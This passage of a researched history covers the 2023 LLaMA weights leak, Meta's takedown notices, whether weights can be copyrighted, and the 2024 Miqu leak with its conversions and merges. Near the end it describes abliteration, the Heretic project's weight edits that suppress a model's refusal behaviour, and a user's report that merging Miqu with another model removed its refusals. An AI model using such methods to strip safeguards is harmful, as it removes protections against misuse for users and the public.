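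Sernau's claim that the best free models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" rested on tests like Vicuna's and Koala's. The reasoning scores suggest a much larger gap, at least between the free models and text-davinci-003. He also gave little weight to where the training data came from. Alpaca, GPT4All, Vicuna and Koala all learned from answers written by OpenAI's models, so they could hardly have made those models irrelevant.

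His timeline is unreliable too. It puts Gerganov's fast 4-bit version on 18 March, eight days after llama.cpp came out, and Vicuna on 19 March, but LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March. It dates GPT4All to 25 March, but Anand and colleagues were still collecting training data on the 26th. Daniel reported that the memo circulated inside Google in early April, yet the timeline runs to 15 April, so either someone added to it or the date is wrong.

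### Which projects needed the leak

Taori and colleagues at Stanford probably didn't use the leaked weights. Academics could apply to Meta for access, and the Stanford team thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked its advice before sharing their own model. The Vicuna and Koala teams also worked at universities and told users to follow LLaMA's licence. None of the three announcements explains how the team got its copy, so this is an inference, but it would be odd for a university group to acknowledge Meta's licence while using a leaked copy.

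*Alpaca-LoRA* did rely on unofficial copies of LLaMA, at least for its users. Less than three hours after uploading the first files, Wang made a change labelled "decapoda". This appears to refer to decapoda-research, a Hugging Face account that hosted copies of LLaMA. A later version by another programmer, also called *alpaca-lora*, includes instructions to load the model from that account. The 4-bit torrents and TheBlokeAI's complete Koala also needed the leak, since they gave the model to people who had no permission from Meta.

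GPT4All is a less certain case. Its makers worked at a company, Nomic AI, and industrial research laboratories could also apply for access to LLaMA. But Anand and colleagues count it among several "grassroots efforts" to fine-tune LLaMA, and mention the leak in the same sentence.

llama.cpp is harder still to sort, because it contains no weights. Gerganov could have written it with an approved copy, and Justine told new users to request access from Meta. Even a connection to 4chan settles little. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, who built a chatbot on the 13B model and said he had downloaded it legitimately.

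So the leak probably was not necessary for the main technical steps. Quantization and low-rank adapters were older ideas, and Stanford published a recipe that anyone could apply to a different model. But the leak gave llama.cpp and the adapters a much larger audience. People waiting for Meta to answer their applications had little use for a program that ran LLaMA at home. With the files freely available, thousands of people could try llama.cpp the same evening, report faults and, like Slaren, fix them.

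Nomic AI's work suggests that hobbyists without LLaMA could have built much the same assistant, only somewhat worse. Users wanted a version of GPT4All for commercial work, which LLaMA's licence ruled out, so the company repeated the procedure with GPT-J, an open model from 2021. On the seven reasoning tests, the adapter version built on GPT-J averaged 58.1, against 60.3 for the one built on LLaMA 7B. The comparison isn't perfect, since the GPT-J version also had some extra training data. GPT-J had no larger version. For its next model, Nomic AI went back to LLaMA, this time the 13B version, and the average rose to 65.3.

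### RedPajama and the other replacements

Another way to judge the leak's contribution is by how soon others could replace LLaMA without its weights. In mid-April, several research groups and Together AI, a company that provides computing for AI, announced RedPajama, a project to rebuild LLaMA openly. They began with the training data, which Meta had described in its paper but not released. They gathered text from the same seven kinds of source and adjusted their filters until the amounts roughly matched Meta's.

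| Source | RedPajama (billions of tokens) | LLaMA (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 878 | 852 |
| C4, a cleaned set of web pages | 175 | 190 |
| Code from GitHub | 59 | 100 |
| Books | 26 | 25 |
| Scientific papers | 28 | 33 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 25 |
| Stack Exchange | 20 | 27 |

The RedPajama dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, and anyone could download it. Training a model on it was slower, even with 3,072 chips on a US government supercomputer. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) gives scores for a partly trained 7B model on 24 April. The model scored 0.416 on HELM, a broad set of language tests, compared with 0.400 for Pythia-7B, an older open model with the same architecture, and 0.465 for LLaMA 7B. It still had more than half its training to go. On 3 May, Willison noted OpenLLaMA, the first openly licensed model he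 had seen that used the RedPajama data. It had been trained on 200 billion of a planned 1 trillion tokens.

Two months after the leak, both of these attempts to copy even the smallest LLaMA were unfinished, and a copy of the 65B model was much further off. But other developers soon caught up with their own models. In Anand and colleagues' results from 1 August, the openly released MPT-7B averaged 64.8 on the reasoning tests and Falcon 7B averaged 65.2, both ahead of LLaMA 13B. Meta had released Llama 2 on 18 July, with weights that anyone could download and most businesses could use. LMSYS rebuilt Vicuna on Llama 2 in August, according to its own list of releases.

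On this evidence, the leak gave the public a capable model at most about four and a half months early. That estimate may be too low, because none of the replacements was independent of the leak. Together AI chose to copy LLaMA partly because its weights were "readily available for comparison", and cited Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala as models that businesses couldn't use. Meta had also seen what people could do with its first model before it opened the second. Without the leak, Llama 2 might have come out later or under tighter control.

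### How many derivatives

The same results from Anand and colleagues offer a small count of what people had built by 1 August 2023. They list 37 downloadable models, including several versions of some:

| Origin | Number of models |
|---|---|
| The first LLaMA, unmodified | 2 |
| Derivatives of the first LLaMA | 13 |
| Derivatives of Llama 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated to either | 20 |

About a third of the list therefore descended from the leaked model. These 13 include well-known models such as WizardLM and Nous-Hermes, as well as models fine-tuned from Vicuna, which was itself derived from LLaMA. The list covered only models that Nomic AI had chosen to test. The full number on Hugging Face was certainly higher, because users like TheBlokeAI posted each model in several sizes and formats.

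Later totals for the "Llama family" are a poor measure of the leak because they combine models built on the original LLaMA with those built on Llama 2 and its successors. The two Llama 2 derivatives on Nomic AI's list appeared within two weeks of Llama 2's release, and their makers did not need a torrent or an application approved by Meta to get the weights.

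## Meta's attempts to withdraw LLaMA

After closing the leaked download link on 5 March 2023, Meta tried to get copies of LLaMA, and ways to download them, removed from websites. It asked Hugging Face to remove several uploads, and on 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download project. Neither step affected the torrent. In July, Meta let the public download LLaMA's successor.

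### The requests to Hugging Face

Meta had made its first takedown requests by 7 March, when Vice reported them. Vice had seen a notice posted by Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who also cautioned users against uploading LLaMA's weights. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, probably by mistake, since it matches the notices on Hugging Face word for word. The copy it concerned was already offline.

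Hugging Face's staff handled the requests publicly, opening a discussion on the page of each disputed upload and inviting Meta and the uploader to reply there. One discussion, *Legal issue(s)*, concerned a copy of the 65B model. The uploader replied that the upload was "merely a dataset dump" and not intended to infringe anyone's rights, then suggested two other places on Hugging Face to find LLaMA.

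One of those two copies, from a user called ricecake, seems to have disappeared. Hugging Face had directed everyone to a discussion on ricecake's page, including in a notice against a hosted demo, which osanseviero posted for the company in *Legal issue(s)*. A user replied to the notice that the link was dead. Either Hugging Face or ricecake could have deleted the page. The other copy belonged to decapoda-research, the account that Wang's Alpaca-LoRA apparently began using on 13 March, about a week after Meta's first requests.

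The "dataset dump" also survived. In April 2025, its page, *LLaMA-65B*, uploaded by nyanko7, still listed all eight weight files at 16.3 GB each, the same size as the leaked ones. The page labelled them with an "openrail" licence, which permits reuse with some restrictions, though Meta had never offered LLaMA on such terms. A year later, the files were still being downloaded 61 times a month.

Smaller copies were downloaded much more. *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, an unofficial copy of the 7B model from jeffwan, had 11,946 downloads in a month in the spring of 2025. Its owner had offered on the page to delete it if anyone got in touch to say it broke a policy, but apparently nobody from Meta did.

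Meta seems to have shown even less interest in derivatives. In another Hugging Face discussion, also called *Legal issue(s)*, a user complained that the programmer ehartford had posted a complete fine-tuned LLaMA instead of delta weights. Someone replied that Meta would be sending DMCA notices if it objected. The model's owner agreed to switch to delta weights anyway, "out of respect, not legal obligation". Another user thought the site held dozens or even hundreds of similar models that had drawn no complaint. That number is a guess, but it fits with how openly TheBlokeAI and others were posting such models.

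### The notice to GitHub

OpSec Online, a company acting for Meta, sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub on 20 March. The notice named LLaMA as the copyrighted work and listed one address as infringing, that of Presser's llama-dl project. By then the project had been online for 15 days, Gerganov had published llama.cpp, and Stanford had announced Alpaca.

GitHub users can make their own copy of a project, called a fork. OpSec's representative wrote that, after looking at a "representative number" of forks, they believed all or most infringed as much as the original did. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub accepted this and applied the notice to all 403, including Presser's own.

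The takedown was smaller than the number suggests. An archived copy of llama-dl, as shawwn had written it by the early hours of 5 March, contains just two files, a page of instructions and a short script called llama.sh. The script downloaded the weights, at first from Meta's server and then from Presser's storage at Cloudflare. Forking the repository copied the script, so all 403 forks and originals could have been downloading the same files from one place.

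Meta still had an argument against llama-dl, a script that existed only to help people download LLaMA. OpSec had accused GitHub of hosting "and/or facilitating" downloads, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says that distributing software can itself infringe copyright if it induces people to copy protected works. Meta would have had to show that LLaMA was a protected work, but not that GitHub hosted any weights.

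The notice did not affect the mirror at Cloudflare or the copies on Hugging Face and people's own disks. It also could not stop the torrent, because a takedown notice has to identify where the material is, typically with a web address, as the Mass Law Blog explains, and the people sharing a torrent are spread across many private computers. Even the script remained available outside GitHub, on at least one independent code server.

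OpSec also asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. There is no sign that Presser lost his account.

### Whether Presser fought the takedown

To contest the takedown with a counter-notice, Presser had to:

1. Identify the material and where it was.
2. Swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that its removal was due to a mistake or misidentification.
3. Give a name, postal address, email address and telephone number.
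4. Agree that a federal court may hear the case, and agree to accept legal papers from the company that complained.
5. Sign it.

If the user sends a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the company has sued. If the user doesn't respond, the material stays down. GitHub doesn't decide who is right, so the procedure favours whoever is willing to go to court. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* describes a later case in which the games company Take-Two accused a long-running fan project of sharing leaked source code. Take-Two did not sue in time, and GitHub restored the project.

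Presser published a draft counter-notice dated 31 March 2023. A chatbot probably wrote it, since the text comes after an instruction to draft a counter-notice arguing that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data. His name, address and telephone number were still blank, and GitHub requires all three, so he could not have sent the draft as it stood.

The draft also left out his easiest argument, that llama-dl contained no part of LLaMA, and focused on whether LLaMA was copyrightable. The most valuable thing in the script was a web address, and web addresses generally don't qualify for copyright, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*.

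He probably did send a finished version. In early 2024, Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised a Business Insider report by Kali Hays that the user had filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub then restored the material, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. This account is second-hand and has no dates. If GitHub received the counter-notice on 31 March, its waiting period would have ended between 10 and 14 April, which would fit the description of the removal as brief.

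The evidence that llama-dl was restored comes from Hays's reporting. A later copy of the instructions at the project's GitHub address doesn't prove it, because a search index can keep a page long after the original has gone.

### Copyright in weights

Meta could use a takedown notice only if copyright protected LLaMA's weights, which is doubtful. American copyright covers original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register an image because the applicant had named a machine as its sole author. A training program set LLaMA's weights automatically, and no engineer chose their individual values.

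Meta could answer that its engineers were the authors, because they chose the architecture, the training text, the proportions of each source and when to stop training. A photographer makes similar choices and owns the copyright in the photograph, even though the camera records every detail. But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, whereas nobody at Meta could have predicted the weights' values. The engineers' creative choices may be easier to find in the code and the selection of data than in the weights. *Thaler* doesn't settle this, because the applicant had disclaimed any human author.

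The cost of training doesn't help Meta claim copyright in the weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory, and held that hard work cannot substitute for originality. A million chip-hours of training is a great deal of work, but it doesn't make the weights original, and machines did it rather than people.

Another objection is that weights are functional. Copyright does not cover processes, systems or methods of operation, and LLaMA's weights are useful because of the calculation they perform. Probably the strongest argument for Meta's side is that copyright does cover computer programs, which are also functional. Compiling a program produces a long string of numbers that nobody typed, and American courts have protected such strings since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. The comparison is imperfect because weights,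 unlike compiled code, are not a translation of text that a person wrote.

Presser's draft also relied on merger, a rule that denies copyright protection where there are only one or two ways to express an idea. That argument is weaker because there are many ways to "express" a model like LLaMA. Training starts from random values, so a second run on the same data would produce different weights that worked about as well. But those differences would come from chance rather than an author's choices, which is still a problem for Meta's copyright claim.

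The last common objection is that LLaMA was trained on other people's writing. The draft's claim that most of the training data was in the public domain confuses publicly available text with text that nobody owns. A better version of the argument is that LLaMA was an unauthorised adaptation of copyrighted books, since the law doesn't protect the parts of a work that use someone else's material unlawfully.

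The courts have so far been unsympathetic to that idea. A group of authors sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and in November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed as "nonsensical" their claim that the LLaMA models were themselves adaptations of their books (quoted in Willison, 2023). On 25 June 2025, he ruled that Meta's training on the works of thirteen authors was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. He found the use so "highly transformative" that the authors needed to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, which they failed to do (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*).

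Some commentators, including Franklin Graves of the website IP Watchdog, according to Plagiarism Today, saw hypocrisy in a company that trained on others' work without permission and then claimed copyright in the result. But the two positions can be consistent. A historian may make fair use of other people's books and still hold copyright in her own. It would be harder for Meta to reconcile them if it described a model as mere statistical facts about language when authors sued, and as an original work when someone copied it.

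### Trade secrets and contracts

A developer has other legal tools that do not depend on authorship. The table gives a simplified account of how they work in the United States.

| | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | An original work with a human author | Information valuable because it is secret, and reasonable efforts to protect it | An agreement, and a breach of it |
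| Whom it can pursue after a leak | Anyone who makes or distributes copies | The leaker, and others who knew or should have known that the files came from a breach | People who accepted the agreement |
| Whether a DMCA notice is available | Yes | No | No |

Trade secret law fits LLaMA badly, though it suits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. Meta had sent the files to an unknown number of outsiders, perhaps to almost any academic who asked, through personal links that worked for anybody who had them. A court might have questioned whether these were reasonable efforts to keep the weights secret. Even if LLaMA was a secret on 1 March, it was hard to call it one a week later. Meta could still have sued the leaker for disclosing it, but would have had little chance of stopping people who found the model once it was in general circulation.

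Meta's clearest claim was for breach of contract, against the approved applicant who shared the files. The licence prohibited passing on the permission to use LLaMA, and Meta had a list of the people who had accepted it. But a 4chan user who downloaded the torrent had not agreed to the licence. Meta could not have used trade secret or contract law to get a web page removed just by sending an email, so if it wanted copies taken down within days, it had to claim copyright, however uncertain that claim was.

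No American court appears to have ruled on whether weights qualify for copyright. *Thaler* was about an image, and *Kadrey* was about training data. One reason may be that disputes over weights rarely reach a judge. The DMCA protects websites from liability if they remove material after a complaint, so they have good reason to remove it without resolving the legal question. By early 2025, Hugging Face was doing this with weights. When the AI company Slingshot AI complained about an upload, pierric wrote for Hugging Face in *Legal issue(s)* that it was "required to remove access" on receiving a DMCA notice, and invited the uploader to send a counter-notice. This response was much firmer than the open-ended discussion Hugging Face had held over LLaMA two years earlier.

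Even if Meta owns LLaMA's weights, to claim rights over a fine-tuned model it would also have to show that the model is legally an adaptation of them. That is easy to believe of a full copy in which most weights have barely changed, but less obvious for an adapter like Wang's, which contains none of the original weights.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask for an explanation. They wrote as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread.

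The senators' criticism had some merit, since Clark had offered to bet on a leak before it happened and Meta's own server had sent the files to strangers. Their description of the release as "unrestrained and permissive" was less persuasive, because Meta had restricted LLaMA more than the developers of BLOOM or GPT-NeoX had restricted their models. The senators also acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and that limiting control of AI to a few companies could stifle competition.

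The letter contained nine numbered questions, with answers due on 15 June. Those closest to the leak were about:

- any assessment Meta had made, before the release, of how likely LLaMA was to spread and what would follow
- how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them
- its technical and administrative safeguards against a leak
- what it had done since to limit the damage and track how people used the model, with copies of any DMCA notices or cease-and-desist letters
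- whether it had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead of the files

The senators requested the takedown notices to find out what Meta had tried. They did not ask Meta to recall LLaMA, and they evidently did not think a recall was possible, since they wrote that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

Meta does not appear to have published the number of applicants it approved, or other details that would fill gaps in the story. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the technology news site VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI research".

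The experts VentureBeat interviewed mostly sided with Meta. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram", meant to intimidate companies without actually regulating them. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open version of LLaMA, considered it a misguided attempt to limit access to a new technology. Thierer's general politics and Prakash's business gave them reasons to dislike the letter.

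Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, gave a more specific defence. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but thought its models were too small and weak to pose an unacceptable risk. He also argued that the release had made little difference, because a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just published a better 40-billion-parameter model, Falcon. That argument is fair for June but doesn't work for March, when people outside the approved group had no comparable model to download.

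### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. Anyone who gave Meta their contact details and accepted the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* could have the weights. Meta promoted the model as open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* disputes this because the licences for Llama 2 and later versions do not meet the organisation's definition of the term.

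The new arrangement fixed a weakness of the old one, because everyone who downloaded Llama 2 from Meta had agreed to a contract, whereas most people with the first LLaMA had not. Under a later Llama licence, reproduced by CrowdStrike, users own the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the underlying model. The release of Llama 2 did not make the leaked copies of the first model legitimate, since the agreement covered only Llama 2, but it gave people much less reason to want them.

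The leak may have pushed Meta into openness. The timing fits, and Meta had seen in the intervening months that outsiders would improve its models for free, the advantage that Sernau described in his Google memo. The leak had also shown that an application form would not keep a popular model contained.

There is no direct evidence that the leak led Meta to loosen its terms, and there is some evidence against it. Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023, before it released the first model, so the leak did not cause it to build a successor. It had released earlier language models to researchers and already described itself as committed to open science. The senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success. Given these views, Meta might have loosened its terms without the leak.

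The leak may have influenced the terms or date of Llama 2's release without being the reason for it, and it clearly did not deter Meta. If Meta had regretted losing control of LLaMA, it could have kept Llama 2 behind an API, as the senators suggested, but it released the weights instead. Mistral was more relaxed from the beginning and did not publicly demand removal when its own model leaked in January 2024.

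### The Heretic notice

Meta was still attempting takedowns in May 2026, when a firm acting for the company emailed a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes free software for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse requests. The method, known as abliteration, looks for a pattern in the model's internal calculations that is associated with refusal, then edits the weights to suppress it. According to Heretic's page, this avoids the expense of further training. The project also publishes models that its members have already altered.

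Heretic responded on Reddit. According to Techyon's summary, *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project said it was "recanting" and had removed all derivatives of Meta's Llama models from the weight repositories it controlled. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes the same removals. The statement was at least partly a joke. Its writer, p-e-w, signed as "Chief Heretic" and professed to want AI to remain under the control of "those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reported this as the project's sincere position.

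Unlike llama-dl, which was a script, Heretic distributed altered weights, and these came from models Meta had chosen to publish. Meta may therefore have had a claim under its licence as well as any claim in copyright. Neither summary identifies the legal basis of the notice, so it is unclear whether Meta still relies on a claim to own the weights.

The removal from the project's own repositories was complete, unlike Meta's earlier attempt to remove LLaMA from Hugging Face. But Heretic kept its software, which anyone with a copy of Llama could use to make a similar model again. The project also mirrored the software on Codeberg, a German code-hosting service, and announced plans for more mirrors and for technical measures to keep its models available without depending on any single provider.

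## Miqu, the Mistral model leaked in January 2024

Nearly eleven months after LLaMA leaked, a user called miqudev uploaded a model with about 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face without explanation. Three days later, the head of Mistral AI confirmed that it was one of the company's old models. By then, other users had converted the files into a form that was easier to train further.

Mistral had released the weights of its Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B models, but it offered its best model, Mistral Medium, only through an API that it launched in December 2023. Second State, a company that makes software for running models, wrote that Mistral had introduced Medium as a prototype still in testing. By 10 January, Medium ranked level with Anthropic's Claude in LMSYS's public comparisons, based on more than 6,000 votes. Hobbyists couldn't download Medium, so they were sure to want a leaked copy.

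### From upload to confirmation

VentureBeat dated the upload to "on or about" 28 January 2024. An anonymous user, possibly miqudev, posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. In *miqu 70b*, miqudev called the model the "first model in the potential series" and added a few lines of instructions, which gave Mistral's prompt format and told users not to change a setting for long texts. miqudev did not name a developer or give a licence.

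The upload contained three files, quantized to about 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. There was no 16-bit version.

People soon suspected that Miqu came from Mistral. Some read "miqu" as short for "Mistral quantized". The model also used Mistral's prompt format, though anyone can train a model to do that. Dataconomy (2024) covered a 30 January post that matched Miqu's answers in Russian to Mistral Medium's. This was better evidence, but a model trained on Mistral Medium's answers might have given the same ones. Smol AI's *Model*, a newsletter's digest of online discussion, lists that possibility among the theories circulating, along with a straightforward leak and a fine-tuned Llama 2.

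Nexesenex, in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, looked at the files themselves. Llama models keep track of each token's position in a text using a setting called theta, which is normally 10,000 in Llama 2. Miqu's was 1,000,000. Meta's Code Llama had the same value, and its 70B version came out at about the same time, so Miqu could have been a disguised copy. Nexesenex measured the perplexity of both models at 2-bit precision (lower is better):

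| Theta and length of passage | Miqu | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, with 512 tokens | 5.34 | 6.57 |
| 1,000,000, with 512 tokens | 4.65 | 9.79 |
| Default setting, with 6,144 tokens | 3.69 | 153.56 |

Miqu predicted text better with a setting of 1,000,000, and Code Llama did better with 10,000, so their developers had evidently trained them differently. On long passages, Code Llama's predictions got much worse while Miqu's improved. The tests ruled out the possibility that Miqu was Code Llama, but they couldn't show that it was Mistral's.

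Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly". (A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy.) Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. It finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee.

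Smol AI's headline described the model as a confirmed "early Mistral-medium checkpoint", meaning a version saved earlier in training, but Mensch's post didn't confirm this or call the model Mistral Medium. The similar answers suggest that the two models were closely related, but they don't show that one was an earlier version of the other.

### How good it was

Miqu's most famous result came from EQ-Bench, a test in which a model reads a tense dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels various emotions. On 30 January, a user called N8 Programs ran the 4-bit file and got 83.5, a score that only GPT-4 had beaten, according to the post quoted by TechBriefly (2024). Mistral Medium had scored lower. Other tests showed a larger gap between Miqu and GPT-4:

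| Test | Version of Miqu | Miqu | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench (emotions in dialogue) | 4-bit | 83.5 | Higher |
| German data protection exams | 5-bit | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 16-bit conversion | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16-bit conversion | 67.7% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Not stated | About 61% | 67.0% |

TechBriefly also reported the exam result, and Second State quoted the post with the HumanEval score. Miqu's MMLU and GSM8K scores come from 152334H's page for *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a 16-bit conversion of the leaked files. The last three GPT-4 scores are those OpenAI published in March 2023. OpenAI ran its own tests, so the gaps are approximate, but differences of 11 points on MMLU and 24 on GSM8K are probably too large to be explained by testing methods alone.

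N8 Programs defended EQ-Bench by pointing out that its scores correlated with MMLU scores at 0.97. A correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that any particular model will do equally well on both benchmarks. Miqu was close to GPT-4 on EQ-Bench but well behind it on MMLU.

Small differences between these scores mean little. 152334H ran GSM8K on the same model with the same number of worked examples and got 70.4 per cent, almost three points above the score in the table. The German exams had only 18 questions, and Miqu did no better on them than Mixtral, which anyone could already download.

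The choice of testing software can matter even more. Nexesenex got 47 per cent on a 313-question version of MMLU with the 2-bit file. Heavy rounding can't be the main reason for the low score, since a 3-bit file reached only 50 per cent. His software probably used a harder scoring method. He got 36 per cent in a similar test of a Llama 2 70B model adapted for long texts, so Miqu still looked much better than other models of its size and origin.

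VentureBeat and Slashdot ran headlines that misleadingly called Miqu new, open-source and close to GPT-4's performance. Mistral had finished the model's main training four months earlier. It had not published the weights, given the public a licence to use them, or released the training data and code. The claim about GPT-4 relied mostly on EQ-Bench.

Miqu was an old private model, and probably the best one people could download at the time. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral in most early community tests. A tester quoted by Second State placed it just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On 26 February, Mistral released a different model, Mistral Large, through its API. Willison judged that model to be in the same class as GPT-4, though perhaps not quite as good.

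### Turning 5-bit weights back into 16-bit ones

The leaked files were convenient for running Miqu but awkward for changing it. Most tools for fine-tuning and merging expect ordinary 16-bit weights. Users therefore **dequantized** the 5-bit file, which means they rewrote its rounded values in 16-bit format. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The 5-bit file divides the weights into small blocks. For each block, it stores a minimum value and a step size. For each weight, it stores a whole number from 0 to 31.
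2. The converter multiplies that whole number by the step size and adds the minimum.
3. It writes the result as a 16-bit number.
4. It rearranges the tables of weights into the order that the training software expects.

Suppose a block has a minimum of −0.31 and a step size of 0.02. Three made-up weights would change as follows:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
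| Mistral's original | 0.1234 | 0.1268 | −0.0871 |
| Number in the 5-bit file | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| Value after dequantization | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.09 |

The first value in the last row is −0.31 + 22 × 0.02 = 0.13. The first two weights were different in Mistral's original, but both became 22 in the 5-bit file. Dequantization can't restore the difference because the file doesn't record which weight was larger.

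The 16-bit format is still useful because it can store values that the 5-bit format can't. If fine-tuning needs to move a weight from 0.13 to 0.133, a 16-bit file can store the change almost exactly. In the 5-bit file, the next value up is 0.15, so the weight would go back to 0.13. Merging has the same problem, since the average of 0.13 and 0.10 is 0.115, which falls between two values the 5-bit file can store.

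Storing the model's 69 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each makes the file much larger, at 138 GB. alpindale posted an early conversion in *miqu-1-70b-pytorch* as a 48.8 GB file. That is about 5.7 bits per weight, so the file can't have held the whole model at 16 bits.

152334H then published a version that did, remarking that its tables were arranged "less wrongly" than alpindale's. To check the conversion, 152334H prompted both it and the original 5-bit file for "high camp prose" about a catgirl. The two outputs began with the same 22 words and then diverged. Small differences in calculation can cause this, because one different word changes everything that follows. The matching opening suggests that the conversion worked, at least roughly.

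Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* dates 152334H's version to 30 January, the day before Mensch confirmed the leak. On a conversion's discussion page, cekal described the model's origin as "unconfirmed as of Jan 30". Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat, called 152334H's files a "good unquantized version" of Miqu, but they were unquantized only in format. As far as anyone knows, Mistral's own 16-bit weights never leaked.

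Other people compressed the model further. Nexesenex requantized the 5-bit file into many new sizes, using sample text to decide which weights needed the most careful rounding. His 2-bit version had a better perplexity than miqudev's (4.22 against 4.31), even though he had started from weights that were already rounded. By mid-March he had made a version with under 2 bits per weight that fitted on a 16 GB graphics card. It scored 80.6 per cent on HellaSwag, compared with 88.1 per cent for his 3-bit version.

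### What people built on Miqu

The first derivatives came within days:

| Model | Date in 2024 | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiquMaid v1 | 31 January | Quick fine-tuning | None |
| BoreanGale-70B | 2 February | Merge with WinterGoddess | Average of 76.48 on six tests |
| Senku-70B | 6 February | Low-rank adapter | 85.09 on EQ-Bench |
| Midnight Miqu v1.0 | 29 February | Merge with Midnight Rose | None |
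| Midnight Miqu v1.5 | 11 March | Merge of v1.0 with Tess-70B | Better in some of its maker's tests |
| Miqu-MS-70B | 30 March | Merge of three earlier models with Miqu | None |
| ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1 | 3 April | Merge of Senku with Miqu | 83.07 on EQ-Bench |

MiquMaid's makers, Undi and IkariDev, released it on the day of Mensch's post. They wanted to see how well fine-tuning Miqu worked, according to Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), and warned users that the model was highly experimental.

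Senku attracted more attention. Shinoji Research's *Senku-70B-Full* lists the full training settings. Shinoji Research loaded 152334H's version at 4 bits and trained an adapter for one pass over SlimOrca, a set of instructions with GPT-4's answers. Featherless' *Senku-70B-Full* (2024) dates the model to 6 February, nine days after miqudev's upload.

Senku's maker called it the first open-weight model to "dethrone GPT-4" on EQ-Bench. If both this claim and N8 Programs' result are right, GPT-4 scored between 83.5 and 85.09, less than 1.6 points above Miqu. Senku scored 84.89 with Mistral's prompt format and 85.09 with another format, ChatML, but ChatML also lowered its GSM8K score from 77.2 to 71.0.

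*MT-Bench Results*, a test by leonardlin, was much less favorable to Senku. MT-Bench scores two-part conversations out of 10. GPT-4 averaged 8.99, Senku 7.99 and GPT-3.5 7.94. A model with only 7 billion parameters scored 7.96, which leonardlin attributed to overfitting, meaning its training fit the test too closely. The test used Llama 2's prompt format, which may have put Senku at a disadvantage. Even so, a single EQ-Bench result was poor evidence that Senku had overtaken GPT-4.

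Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six automatic tests, didn't show much improvement over the leaked model either. Miqu scored 76.59 and Senku 75.44. BoreanGale scored 76.48, but its maker had left most of Miqu's weights in place and fully switched only about 10 per cent, according to Featherless' *BoreanGale-70B* (2024). These fine-tunes and merges may have changed Miqu's style more than its abilities, much as the early assistants did with LLaMA.

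The largest merges added layers to Miqu's 80. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram stacked three overlapping runs of 40 layers (1–40, 21–60, and 41–80), so the middle 40 layers appear twice. The resulting model has 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters. In *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, wolfram made a 120B model with 137 layers by alternating sections of Miqu with sections of lzlv, another 70B model.

It's surprising that such models work at all, since each layer learned to expect input from the one directly before it. A user called ChuckMcSneed tried a later version of the 120B merge and found that it wrote well. In *Performance*, a discussion on wolfram's page, he reported that lzlv had "decensored" Miqu enough that he no longer needed trick prompts to get past its refusals. This was one user's impression, but it suggests that merging can weaken a model's safeguards even without fine-tuning.

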